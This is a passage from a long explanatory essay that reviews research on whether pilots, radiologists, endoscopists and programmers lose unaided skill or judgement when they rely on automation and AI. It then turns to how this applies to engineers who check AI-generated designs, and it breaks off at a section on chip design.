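Simulator checks test pilots directly, but they mainly show whether pilots meet a minimum standard. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed one, including the 22% whom the examiner then rated as weaker. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also warns in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It suggests mixing in unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight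 director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

The FAA began to encourage more hand-flying in a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found an increase in handling errors. The agency asked airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload was low. By 2017, when it issued a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, it had added manual manoeuvres to the required training, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed. The BEA had asked European regulators for regular stall exercises at high altitude. The 2022 circular goes further than the first alert and encourages pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially a whole flight, but airlines don't have to follow it.

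None of these documents specifies how much hand-flying is enough. Both the 2017 alert and the 2022 circular advise against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. That is sensible given the studies above. Ebbatson's correlation suggests that recent manual approaches help, but it doesn't show whether a pilot needs three a month or eight.

There is little evidence that the measures work. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airlines' refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would fit Duncan's doubts about whether practice on known faults prepares people for unknown ones. Still, seven pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

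The researchers recommend more frequent practice of the mental skills, possibly on cheap computer-based simulators. They also consider training pilots to monitor more actively, but are less sure this can work, because people struggle to stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

The FAA has drawn up a survey asking airlines what they did in response to its 2017 alert. It could show how many airlines changed their policies, but not whether their pilots fly any better. To find out, an airline could randomly assign pilots to extra hand-flying or their normal routine, then test both groups on the same unfamiliar failure a year later. Random assignment would avoid the problem with Ebbatson's result, which is that better pilots may have chosen to practice more.

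### How far pilots resemble design checkers

The Air France crew had less than a minute before the stall warning became continuous. An engineer who has forgotten how to estimate a beam's depth can spend an afternoon relearning it, so being slow is a much smaller problem for her than for a pilot. Pilots' loss of fine control of the aircraft is even less of a concern for engineers, because checking a drawing takes no dexterity.

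Extra time helps an engineer only if she knows she needs it. Casner's pilots had the chart in front of them and still flew past the point where they should have turned back, because they didn't stop to ask what came next. An engineer with a week to review a foundation could skip the fatigue-life check for the same reason. The pilots' navigation errors therefore seem more relevant to engineering than anything about how they handled the aircraft.

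Pilots also usually get a clear signal when the automation hands over control. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected, the displays changed and messages appeared. An engineer may have no sign that a design is the one in 200 that needs her attention, because a faulty design may have passed every test. Casner and colleagues had to disable the fault warnings to create a comparable situation, and even then the false readings disagreed with other instruments or with the behaviour of the aircraft. A design whose specification contains the wrong load may still be internally consistent.

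Pilots are also easier to test than structural engineers. Every pilot in the Munich study flew the same approach and was scored on distance from the ideal path. An airline can test a thousand pilots on the same engine failure and repeat the test next year. Structural engineers have no single ideal design to compare against, and an AI system may give them a shape that no one has built before. An engineer might score well every year at finding faults planted in ordinary steel frames and still not know where to look for faults in a floating foundation.

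## Do doctors read images less well after working with AI?

Checking designs is more like searching medical images for disease than like flying a plane. A radiologist looks for a fault in something she didn't make, most of the images are normal, and she can usually take a second look. Her accuracy is also easier to measure than an engineer's, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which of her answers were right. Researchers have measured how well doctors perform while an AI advises them more often than how well they perform once it is turned off.

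### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI, though no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

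| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

The experiment can't show how often AI misleads radiologists at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists also never read images without a suggestion. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show how much the right suggestions helped or the wrong ones hurt. If the inexperienced group would have graded 60% of the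 images correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, the right suggestions raised it by 40 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 20.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' eyes also settled less often and more briefly in these cases.

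An engineer is in the same position when a faulty design passes its automatic tests, because nothing warns her of the fault. In the earlier example, five faulty designs passed the tests, and an engineer with a 60% catch rate missed two of them. If the clean test report lowered her catch rate in the same proportion as the missing prompts lowered the readers', she would catch about 33% and miss more than three. With only ten readers and a set of images chosen to include many AI errors, the study is too small and unrepresentative to estimate the size of the effect in everyday work, but the direction is worrying.

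Knowing that AI advice can be wrong may not protect people from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received sound suggestions from a language model. The others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

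### Why screening can still improve

Real AI systems are right often enough that their help can outweigh the cases in which they mislead. The largest randomised test in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. It assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

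AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). It needed 44% fewer readings and produced 772 false alarms, against 765 with standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reports the cancers found between screening rounds. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all cancers and standard screening 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

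Other trials found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and with a Korean study in which AI supported a single reader and detection rose by 14%.

The Swedish radiologists used their own judgment rather than simply following the AI's risk rating. They were told to call back every woman in the AI's highest-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 39%. The procedure may have helped them to think for themselves, because they had to form a view before seeing the AI's marks on the image, which stayed hidden until the end of the reading. They could see the risk score from the start, and Hernström and colleagues hoped it would counter the tendency to miss rare targets by alerting radiologists to the images in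 which cancer was more likely.

Sánchez cites a different kind of task, in which 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can easily check a spot that an AI marks on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, engineers should expect less help from AI with a whole structural design than radiologists get with a mammogram.

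None of this shows what happened to the radiologists' own skill. In the Swedish trial, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants and 5.0 in the full trial. That rules out a collapse, but the full trial includes the interim participants, so a slow decline could easily go unnoticed.

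No known long-term study measures how well radiologists read images without AI after years of using it. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study that directly examined the loss of unaided skill among doctors, and it concerned colonoscopy. The search missed at least two other colonoscopy studies, so it may have missed work on radiologists too.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

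In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor finds them is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark possible polyps on the live video, and they generally help. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which doctors at every skill level found more adenomas with AI.

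Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so they used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

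Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' sex, age and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma after were 0.69 times the odds before (0.53 to 0.89).

A detection rate differs from a catch rate because it also counts patients who have no adenoma to find. If a share *p* of patients have at least one adenoma, and the doctor finds one in a share *c* of those patients, then

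detection rate = *p* × *c*.

If 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds adenomas in 71% of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4%. The rate drops to 22.4% if the doctor finds them in only 56% of those patients, but it also drops that far if the doctor still finds them in 71% and only about 32% of patients have an adenoma.

The patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The analysis adjusted for both, though it only split age into two groups, divided at 60. Adjusting for the reason for the examination was harder because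 it was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues raise the second possibility. They add that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. The study included no clinics that never adopted AI, which could have helped to decide between the two explanations.

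The extra work might itself explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Some of the larger falls may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large declines at the centres that started highest.

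If the fall is real, it may reflect a change of habit more than a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's mark might search less actively even when working without AI. This wouldn't be automation bias in the strict sense, because there would be no AI output to accept.

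van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published in response to the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and that hospitals should preserve unaided skill with scheduled practice. The Polish data can't confirm that the doctors' attention went anywhere useful. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

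### Norwegian doctors after AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, 3,274 of them without AI. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

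| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, all experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues, everyone | 29.7% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | No |

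The inexperienced doctors' odds ratio, which takes account of who did each colonoscopy, is close to 1, even though the group's average detection rate rose by more than four points. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last, which raised the average without anyone getting better.

None of the Norwegian changes is statistically significant, but a modest loss remains possible. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian and Polish intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough calculation suggests that, if the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time, so the studies' results conflict less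 than their conclusions do.

Only the Polish ratio is adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues mention such an adjustment in their abstract, but they included a factor in the adjusted analysis only if it showed some link with detection by itself, and the change from before to after did not. The lack of adjustment matters most for the inexperienced doctors. Their patients in the last phase were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors in the study found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so the new mix of patients could have hidden a decline.

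A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one Japanese centre for three years. It compared 2,356 patients whose doctors had AI with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors did not. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the same doctors could work with and without it. The researchers kept a running total of successes and failures to see whether detection was rising or falling. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept up a higher rate, and the others showed no significant change.

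*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre, that no beginners took part and that developers of the AI were among the researchers. It also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, since all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

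### Why the results may differ

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese result doesn't fit this easily, because those doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work, and for much longer, without getting worse. The Polish doctors might have recovered as they got used to switching, but nobody has reported what happened after the first three months.

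The studies also counted different growths, which may matter. The Polish study counted lab-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. A doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would look worse only in the Polish study. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. That is consistent with doctors missing mainly small growths, but the numbers are too low to confirm this.

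The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI. They found polyps in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 26.7% with it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked using it. If they ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill because of it. The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the AI was on, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for patients. They are the better test of whether reliance does harm, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

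They were also still learning. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and if they would otherwise have improved in that time, a flat result could hide a loss of skill. Any such loss may be small, because Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time itself, and cite a study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies. The Japanese study has the same problem over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who had trained with AI did better when working independently, but they studied only six people.

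The evidence that AI erodes doctors' unaided skill is weak. It rests mainly on one study, in which the patients, the workload and the technology all changed within a few months. Experiments have found more consistently that wrong or missing AI prompts mislead doctors while they are using the AI, but these experiments were small and included unrealistically many AI errors.

### Helping with the search or doing the design

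In nearly all of these studies, AI helped doctors with a search they still did themselves. The closest equivalent in engineering is a program that flags suspicious parts of a drawing. An AI that produces the whole drawing changes the job much more, because the engineer may stop sizing beams, while an endoscopist with AI still inspects the whole bowel. The medical results are therefore better evidence on whether checking aids make checkers careless than on whether people who no longer design can still judge a design.

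The doctors in Poland and Japan also kept practising without AI, on some days or in some rooms. A firm that uses AI on every project gives its engineers no such practice, so the results, especially the Japanese one, may be too optimistic for them.

Engineers probably also get less feedback than endoscopists. When an endoscopist removes a polyp, a laboratory can tell her what it was. An engineer who questions an odd stress figure can rerun the analysis. But if she approves a bracket that is weaker than it should be, the safety margin may keep it from breaking, and she may never learn of the mistake.

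## Do programmers who use AI learn to find its errors?

Programmers have handed over far more of their work to AI than doctors have. In an October 2026 securities filing, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic sells AI, so it probably uses it more than most employers do.

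Suppose that in 2024 an engineer spent half an hour a day reading a colleague's new code. At the same pace, she would now need more than 22 hours to read what that colleague contributes in a day. She has to leave most of it to automatic tests and choose which parts to read herself, and she can only choose well if she knows where errors tend to go unnoticed.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

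*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the trial behind the quiz scores that Scientific American reported. The researchers recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks in the trial. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging, or working out what is wrong with a program and why.

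In the paper, the AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The averages Anthropic published, 50% with AI and 67% without, give a slightly larger gap of 17 points. Either way, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

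The gap was largest on the debugging questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They plausibly attribute it to how many errors people had to work through. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to find the causes, while the typical person with AI ran into one. People seem to learn to diagnose errors partly by making them, so they get less practice when an assistant writes correct code for them.

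Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
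| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who left the checking to the assistant did worst. Those who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But each row covers only two to seven people. As in the earlier puzzle experiment, people who were already struggling may also have asked for more help. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which fits Bainbridge's worry that operators can log readings without taking them in.

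More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. All the participants were new to Trio, so the trial concerns never-skilling and can't show whether AI erodes skills that programmers already have. Experienced engineers still have to learn new tools, so they may be at risk of never-skilling too.

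In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants used AI when they weren't supposed to. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer that tests unaided performance at home should expect the same problem.

### Asking for hints or for answers

A much larger set of trials, though on simpler tasks, also found a difference between people who asked AI for explanations and people who asked it for finished work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. Some had an AI assistant at first, which the researchers then removed without warning. Everyone worked on the last three questions alone and could skip any of them without penalty.

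| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in fraction scores shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

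In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The other 12% said they hadn't used the AI, and they solved 89%.

That last figure is a reason to be careful with the others. Neither the non-users nor the control group used AI, yet their scores differ by 12 points. The people who chose not to use it were probably more able or motivated from the start, even though the pretest, which had only three easy problems, showed no significant difference. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

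Persistence matters in checking because an engineer who sees an odd stress figure has to keep investigating until she can explain it. The participants in these trials had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, while an engineer who is accountable for the design has much more. The participants had used AI for only about ten minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested them straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

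### Finding faults in generated code

None of these trials asked people to find a fault in something an AI had written. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then seeded faults, such as a count that was off by one or a minus sign in place of a plus, in both pieces and in a third the participant had never seen. They had not told participants to expect this test, so nobody had a reason to study the code unusually closely.

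On average, participants found 11% more faults in code they had written themselves than in generated code, and they finished the search 20% faster. This is a modest advantage, since someone who finds three faults in generated code would find about 3.3 in their own. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

The comparison with self-written code mainly shows that programmers who stop writing the code give up the memory of why each line is there. It doesn't quite test checking skill, which concerns designs that somebody else made, and a programmer could lack that memory and still be an excellent checker. The seeded faults were also simple slips, whereas an AI may misunderstand what the program is for and write code that has no such slips but does the wrong thing.

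In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written statements about how a program should behave were correct. They recognised 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were similarly confident in judging both kinds, so their confidence did little to show which judgements needed rechecking.

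Engineers who judged the 955 designs in the earlier example this poorly would catch two or three of the five faulty ones and wrongly reject about 247 sound ones. No employer would tolerate so many false alarms for long, and the engineers might respond by approving nearly everything. Kaufman's experiment had no comparison group of people who had never used AI, so it doesn't show whether using AI had made the programmers worse at judging such statements. Programmers may always have been bad at it. If so, that is a problem for formal verification too, because a proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement.

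Having a second AI review the code doesn't necessarily help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews led them to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. Because the reviews drew their attention to small faults, even developers with the skill to find serious ones could miss them.

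Reviewers' opinions of AI also affect what they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 32 people reviewing code, 12 changed what they looked for when the code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logic errors and more untidy code, while those who trusted it less expected the reverse. One developer with two years' experience thought AI code could pass the usual automatic checks and still be logically wrong.

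### What programmers report about themselves

Surveys can cover longer periods than experiments, but people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Skill is harder to judge than time, so programmers' impressions of their own skill deserve little weight.

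Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code because of AI, but the average engineer reported spending only slightly more time reviewing and somewhat less testing. Among people who answered both times, though, the balance shifted from creating code toward checking it. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not think of glancing over an AI's suggestion as "reviewing".

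Activity logs are consistent with this. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis of open-source projects which found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own after the AI assistant GitHub Copilot arrived. They got more practice at checking code and less at writing it, but the logs can't show how many faults they caught.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 senior software engineering students through a semester-long project in which teams built a web application and could use AI freely. In surveys and focus groups, some students said that they first let the AI decide how the program was structured and later accepted code that they could no longer evaluate. They ended up stuck in a program they didn't understand, so they relied on the AI even more.

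Other students kept their judgement or got it back. Some already knew the technology well, and others realised during the project that they didn't and started learning it. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code and asked it to explain the result. Students also said that relaxed deadlines had helped, as had a lecture and lab on working with AI.

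Cassee and colleagues relied on students' own accounts and didn't measure how many faults anyone missed. They also found that the problem didn't show up in standard multiple-choice survey questions, only when students described it in their own words. An employer who asks engineers in a questionnaire whether they still check AI code properly may get reassuring answers from people who don't.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. They also set participants four maths problems. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest problem, only 48% got the right answer, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

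This is not evidence that AI made them worse, because the study had no group without AI and the participants changed from one survey to the next. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, as expected of harder problems with or without AI. Still, people who overestimate their accuracy this much have little reason to check their answers.

### Practice over several years

The trials lasted minutes or hours, but programmers take years to become good. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used records of 10,419 members of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it in members' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error.

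After the release of ChatGPT, members whose practice showed these traces one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. This held only for members who had not appeared in two major contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who did reach the university contest, a larger shift toward the same pattern went with higher team scores, though this could be chance (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this to mean that people who get through AI-free qualifying rounds tend to use AI to support their practice, while many others use it to avoid practising.

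That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on guessing who used AI. Someone who chose easier problems might have a similar record. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its contests, so some members may have used AI to raise the ratings that Yao uses to measure skill. Even if the 6% is right, it concerns writing programs quickly, and someone who writes them more slowly isn't necessarily worse at checking them.

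Shen and Tamkin's assistant answered questions in a chat window, but programmers now often give whole tasks to AI agents, which edit files and run tests by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they require less thought. Oertel and colleagues cite some early support from a study of 54 students who each built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

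The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of data on experienced programmers. Most of the people in these experiments were students, members of the public or developers learning something new. None of the studies tested how well experienced programmers found faults without AI before and after they adopted it, as the colonoscopy studies did with doctors' detection of polyps. The evidence that AI slows the learning of a new skill is therefore fairly good, at least when people let it do the work, but there is almost no measured evidence on whether experienced programmers are losing their ability to check.

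### Fewer beginners

Junior programmers, who will eventually have to replace retiring veterans, have traditionally learned on routine code and small repairs, which are among the jobs that engineers hand to AI most readily. A commenter in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, described a Catch-22 in which using AI well takes experience, but engineers get that experience by doing the work without AI.

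*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of US payroll records, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. AI may not explain the whole decline, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites this study and one other as early evidence that junior hiring is falling at firms that have adopted AI.

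Fewer students are choosing computer science, too. Business Standard reports figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks enrolment at US colleges, in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Over two years, the field lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students. These figures imply that the undergraduate decline sped up, from about 7% in the first year to more than 12% in the second.

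The number of good checkers won't necessarily fall by 18%, because the students who stay away may be those least interested in programming, and people also come into software from other subjects. A student who started in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and will probably need several more years before anyone trusts her to approve important code. Any shortage would therefore appear well into the 2030s, and employers could not fix it quickly. The loss of junior jobs may do more damage than the fall in enrolment, because it also affects the people who do graduate.

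### AI as a tutor

Having fewer beginners would matter less if AI helped each of them learn faster. Fan describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Here too, people chose how to use the assistant, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

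A trial with about 1,000 high-school maths students avoids that problem, because the researchers decided which kind of AI each student got. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better than students without AI on the practice problems and about the same on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the gains in practice didn't detectably improve what students could do alone.

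Some evidence suggests that using AI at work can have a lasting benefit. Yao cites a study of call-centre employees who, after using an AI assistant, still handled chats faster when the assistant was down than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, but they also had more time on the job by then.

AI's average effect on learning is doubtful. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis of AI in science, technology, engineering and maths teaching that found a positive average effect, though results varied enormously between studies. After a correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily), the evidence favoured no overall effect. An average of this kind mixes tutors that give hints with chatbots that do students' homework, so it is weak evidence of what a good tutor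 could achieve.

Mahmoud also cites research in which stronger novice programmers ignored an AI's bad suggestions, while struggling ones made further mistakes by following them. This is especially worrying for students who will later check AI's work, because those who most need an AI tutor are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

The largest gain Fan reports came from a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The learners did the work and the AI marked it, which is the reverse of how most programmers use AI. Finding faults in code may be easier to teach this way than empathy, because when faults are planted in the code, the AI has a definite right answer to mark against.

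## What must chip engineers still check themselves?

Chip designers write code too. They describe what a circuit should do at each tick of its clock, and software turns the description into millions or billions of transistors. A programmer can fix a mistake with an update, but a chip company usually has to manufacture a new version, which takes months and can cost millions of dollars. Chip companies therefore run a long series of automatic checks before sending a design to the factory, and their engineers have to know what those checks don't cover.

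### From specification to layout

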